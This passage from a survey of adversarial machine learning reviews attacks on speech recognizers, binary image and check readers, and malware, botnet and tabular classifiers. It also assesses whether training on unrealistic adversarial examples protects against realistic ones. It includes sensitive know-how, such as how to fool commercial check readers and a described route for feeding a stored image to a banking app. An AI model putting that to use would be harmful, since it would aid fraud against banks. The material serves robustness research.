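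Success unexpectedly rose from 0% to 40% with stronger masking. The masked version also took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one hour, and it had to keep working in every simulated room as the masking tightened, so the longer optimization may explain the gain. Listeners still heard the change as noise.

Causing errors of any kind is easier. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. Their attack changes the internal features that a speech network extracts from a recording, then produces the altered audio with a vocoder, a network that turns such features into sound. They limited the L2 norm of the change to a tenth of the L2 norm of the features.

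| Attack | No defense | Four kinds of adversarial training | WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% | 6.76% |
| PGD on the waveform | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% | 15.47% |
| Change to the features | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% | 57.03% |

The team computed every attack on the undefended model. PGD might be more effective if it used the defended model's gradient, so the low figures in the second row do not measure white-box robustness. People who transcribed the feature attack's audio made errors on only 5.47% of words.

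Liao and colleagues then played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, against 7.45% for clean recordings treated the same way. They did not play the PGD examples, so it is unclear how much of the attack's resilience to playback comes from changing features instead of samples. For systems that verify a speaker's identity, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) instead trains a network to imitate playback and re-recording while the attack is being computed.

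### Black-and-white images

Software that reads checks and license plates often converts the image to black and white first, so each pixel is 0 or 1. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) explains that rounding pixels back to 0 or 1 undoes small gradient steps, while steps large enough to survive rounding flip a great many pixels at once.

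Their own attack is a greedy search over single-pixel flips and uses no gradient. A lone black pixel on a white background is easy to see, so the attack changes only pixels on the edges of strokes. It saves queries by first trying pixels that had a large effect in the previous round and neighbors of the last flipped pixel.

On handwritten digits and letters, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time. A simpler version without the edge rule fooled one digit classifier on 80% of images by flipping at most 7 of 784 pixels. For about half of 100 printed four-letter words, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract, a widely used text reader, return a different English word. Two-valued pixels therefore block attacks that rely on small steps, but these classifiers are still vulnerable to whole flips. The team compared its attack only with other gradient-free attacks, so the results do not show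 how well gradients could be used to shortlist pixels to flip, as HotFlip does for characters.

Commercial check readers were much harder to fool, because they read the amount in digits and in words separately and flag any mismatch. The attack made both readings give the same wrong amount for 19 of 111 checks (17.1%). In the successes where the software was most confident, the attack flipped about 27 pixels and made about 10,400 queries per check.

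If someone printed and photographed such a check, the camera and the conversion to black and white could easily erase 27 pixels. Balkanski and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid this by making an Android phone pass a stored image file to the banking app in place of the camera's picture.

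## Whether training on invalid examples protects against valid ones

Adversarial training is the standard defense against gradient attacks. During training, an attack alters inputs to raise the loss, and the developer adjusts the classifier's weights so that it labels the altered inputs correctly. This requires many adversarial examples. PGD produces them quickly, but for data other than images they are usually invalid, meaning that they break the rules of the data. Attacks that produce valid examples are slower, and someone has to design them for each kind of data. A developer could therefore save a lot of work if a classifier trained on invalid examples also resisted valid ones.

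### Text, botnet traffic and malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks on seven datasets. For each dataset, they trained one classifier on examples from a low-compute, unrealistic attack and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack, then tested both against realistic attacks.

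| Data | Cheap attack | Time per example | Realistic attack | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (three datasets) | DeepWordBug, which changes characters | 0.15 s | TextFooler, which replaces words | 0.70 s |
| Botnet traffic (three datasets) | PGD | 0.12 s | FENCE | 0.95 s |
| Windows malware (one dataset) | PGD | 0.002 s | AIMED, which edits program files | 45.3 s |

The text tests also used PWWS, another word-replacement attack, which took 0.57 seconds per example. The realistic attacks were 3.8 to 22,650 times slower than the unrealistic ones.

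DeepWordBug might turn "poorly" into "pKorly". It uses no gradients, so the text tests cover unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate in general, not PGD. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. TextFooler's examples are more realistic, but readers often notice its changes too.

The table shows robust accuracy for a language model that the team fine-tuned on film reviews, tweets and news stories.

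| Data | Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News stories | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

PWWS is the fairer test because neither classifier had trained on its examples. Against PWWS, training on invalid examples gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler examples gave. Against TextFooler, it gave 12% to 31%.

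On botnet traffic, training on PGD's unrealistic records protected detectors against FENCE as well as training on FENCE's realistic ones, and it took less computation. Without either kind of training, the three detectors recognized 0%, 71% and 85% of the botnet records that FENCE had altered. With either kind, all three recognized 100%, although none of PGD's training records obeyed the rules. PGD training also did less damage than FENCE training to the detectors' ability to rank botnet records above normal ones. However, the ranking measure ignores the threshold for raising an alarm, so the results don't show whether the detectors reached 100% partly by flagging more normal traffic.

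On malware, training on invalid examples gave almost no protection against valid ones. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers ran PGD on a neural network and added the resulting examples to the forest's training data. They also tried examples from an evolutionary search, with and without validity rules.

| Added training examples | Share that obey the listed rules | Accuracy under AIMED |
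|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| Search without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| Search with rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

Requiring examples to obey the listed rules made no difference here. A feature vector can satisfy all the rules without matching any program an attacker could build. The search with rules was also slow, taking 36 seconds per example.

Training on more invalid examples did not help. The team trained for 20 rounds instead of five on text, and raised the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 on malware. They conclude that invalid examples that bring no improvement in small numbers will not bring any in larger numbers. The malware test was far smaller than it could have been, since PGD generates 6,000 examples in about 12 seconds and could generate millions in the roughly 19 hours that AIMED takes to generate 1,500. But accuracy stayed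 flat when the number quadrupled, so there is little reason to expect millions to help.

### A second malware detector

In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues found the same failure in a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did when it ran, such as which files it opened. Reports average about 1,000 entries, and the attacker could make up to 1,000 changes to each. These attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original model and 72.2% of the time after gradient-based adversarial training.

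The team then trained the model on changes that a real attacker could make. A learning agent added entries to the reports or replaced existing ones, for example by renaming a file everywhere it appeared. It never removed entries, because that could require rewriting the program. After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, the attack success rate was 0%, and the model's accuracy on unaltered reports was still 99%. The final test used a newly trained agent that made the same kinds of edits, so the model might still be vulnerable to other kinds.

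Editing the reports for this training took 45 hours, whereas running every altered program would have taken about seven years. A defender who knows how real edits change the features can train without building the altered programs, but an attacker has to build them.

### Gains that come from false alarms

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues trained the five kinds of tabular network on PGD examples and attacked them with their own method, CAA, which combines a gradient attack with a search. The usual form of PGD ignores relations between features, so if they used it, many of the training records were invalid.

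Their accuracy figures cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, so a network can raise its score without being better protected, by flagging more records of every kind. The table therefore also gives the share of harmless records that each network flags, calculated from the overall accuracy and precision that Simonetto and colleagues published in *Tabular Bench*. Each cell shows the percentage before and after adversarial training.

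| Data | Network | Accuracy under CAA | Accuracy without attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 68.3 → 69.5 | 37 → 39 |
| | TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 69.5 → 73.9 | 38 → 45 |
| | VIME | 2.4 → 10.4 | 67.0 → 65.5 | 36 → 35 |
| | STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 66.4 → 15.6 | 36 → 6 |
| Phishing | RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 94.4 → 95.2 | 6 → 9 |
| | STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 93.3 → 94.3 | 9 → 22 |
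| | TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 93.4 → 99.5 | 5 → 59 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 5.3 → 58.4 | 79.7 → 98.4 | 22 → 98 |

RLN's improvement on the credit data is real, because its false alarms hardly changed. TabNet only appeared to improve, because it raised so many false alarms. On the intensive-care data, it predicted death for 98% of the patients who survived, and on the phishing data it flagged more than half of the legitimate addresses.

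Some networks made the opposite error. After adversarial training, STG recognized only 15.6% of the loans that defaulted, and TabNet recognized none. Both could still rank loans by risk, though somewhat less well. The probability that a random defaulted loan got a higher risk score than a random good one fell from 71% to 68% for STG and from 72% to 66% for TabNet. Adversarial training had mainly shifted their scores relative to the decision threshold. Moving the threshold could restore much of the lost accuracy, but the team would then have to measure robustness again.

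*Tabular Bench* also combined adversarial training with synthetic records. Adding synthetic loans from a generator called TVAE raised VIME's accuracy under attack on the credit data from 10.4% to 66.1%, while false alarms rose only from 35% to 39%. Without adversarial training, the synthetic loans gave no protection, and accuracy under attack was 0.7%. Another generator, GOGGLE, cut RLN's accuracy under attack from 63.0% to 32.0%, so a developer has to test each combination.

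### Changing the context instead of the weights

With a tabular foundation model, a defender can change the labeled records in the context instead of the weights. In 2025, Djilani and colleagues introduced adversarial in-context learning, which works as follows:

1. It divides the context into five parts.
2. It attacks the records in one part while the model uses the other four as context.
3. It replaces the attacked records with their altered versions, keeping the correct labels.
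4. It repeats this for each part, for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original records so that the changes don't accumulate.

The team compared this with ordinary adversarial training of the weights, generating the training examples with either the full CAA or only its faster gradient part, CAPGD. The defense used an L2 budget of 0.3, and the final attack used 0.5. The table gives accuracy under CAA, in percent.

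| Data | Model | No defense | Weights, CAPGD | Weights, CAA | Context, CAPGD | Context, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| | TabICL | 10.2 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| | TabICL | 20.2 | 16.8 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| | TabICL | 30.5 | 14.8 | 32.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

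A context altered by CAA gave the best protection every time. It lowered overall accuracy on unaltered records by at most about two percentage points, so the gains did not come from a large increase in false alarms. Updating the weights helped much less, but the learning rate was very small, and larger updates might have helped more.

CAPGD is designed to keep its records valid, but training on them often gave little protection against CAA. On the phishing data, TabPFNv2 with a CAPGD-altered context kept 94.7% accuracy under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, whose evolutionary search still found adversarial records. Valid training examples are therefore not enough if they come from a weaker attack than the one used against the model.

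On credit scoring, RLN and TabTransformer trained on ordinary PGD examples kept 63.0% and 69.9% accuracy in the same comparison, so foundation models were not the most robust choice even with the best of these defenses.

### Whether direction and size predict the result

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain their results by comparing the changes that unrealistic and realistic attacks make to the same input. They compare direction using the cosine of the angle between the two changes. They measure size by dividing the length of a change by the distance to the nearest real example of the class that the attacker wants to imitate. Training on unrealistic examples should protect against realistic attacks when the changes are similar in both direction and size.

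The last column below is the improvement from training on unrealistic examples divided by the improvement from training on realistic ones. The realistic examples come from TextFooler for text, FENCE for botnet traffic and AIMED for malware.

| Data | Cosine | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
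| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

The two measures distinguish malware from text and botnet traffic but do not explain the difference between those two. The cosines for text fall within the botnet range, and the sizes of the changes match much better for text, yet training on invalid examples worked far better on botnet traffic. The comparison is also uneven because the team measured botnet and malware changes on the features themselves, but text changes on the language model's last internal layer. Any successful attack has to move a text across the same decision boundary in that layer, which probably makes the directions look more alike.

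Dyrmishi and colleagues also attribute the limited benefit on text to TextFooler's examples being more spread out than DeepWordBug's. But their measure of spread adds up distances instead of averaging them, so an attack that succeeds more often scores higher even if its examples are no more varied. And on botnet traffic, training on PGD examples protected against FENCE even though the two attacks' examples formed separate clusters.

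The malware figures also have problems. Three attacks have the same cosine with AIMED, 0.39, although PGD changed nearly every feature and the searches changed only a few. The published standard deviation for size is zero for AIMED. For the search with rules it is 629, which is impossible for 1,500 examples with a mean of 0.02. If the two standard deviations were swapped, a few extreme programs could account for most of AIMED's average of 42.

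In the botnet tests, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Training on PGD examples could therefore teach the detector not to rely on the feature that FENCE exploits, even if the rest of each record was impossible. This more specific explanation fits the botnet results better. In the malware tests, by contrast, AIMED altered many features that describe imported system functions, while the searches mostly altered byte frequencies.

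This explanation also came after the results. The three kinds of data differed in their classifiers and training methods as well as in their attacks. For instance, the botnet detectors were trained on new adversarial examples generated throughout training, while the random forest was trained on one fixed set. A direct test would make PGD change the same malware features as AIMED, by similar amounts, and check whether training on the resulting examples helps. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose steering attacks that need little compute towards realistic ones in this way, but leave it to future work.

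Even a reliable rule based on overlap would save developers less work than it seems to, because measuring the overlap requires some realistic adversarial examples. A developer who has those can use them to directly test the classifier trained on unrealistic ones.
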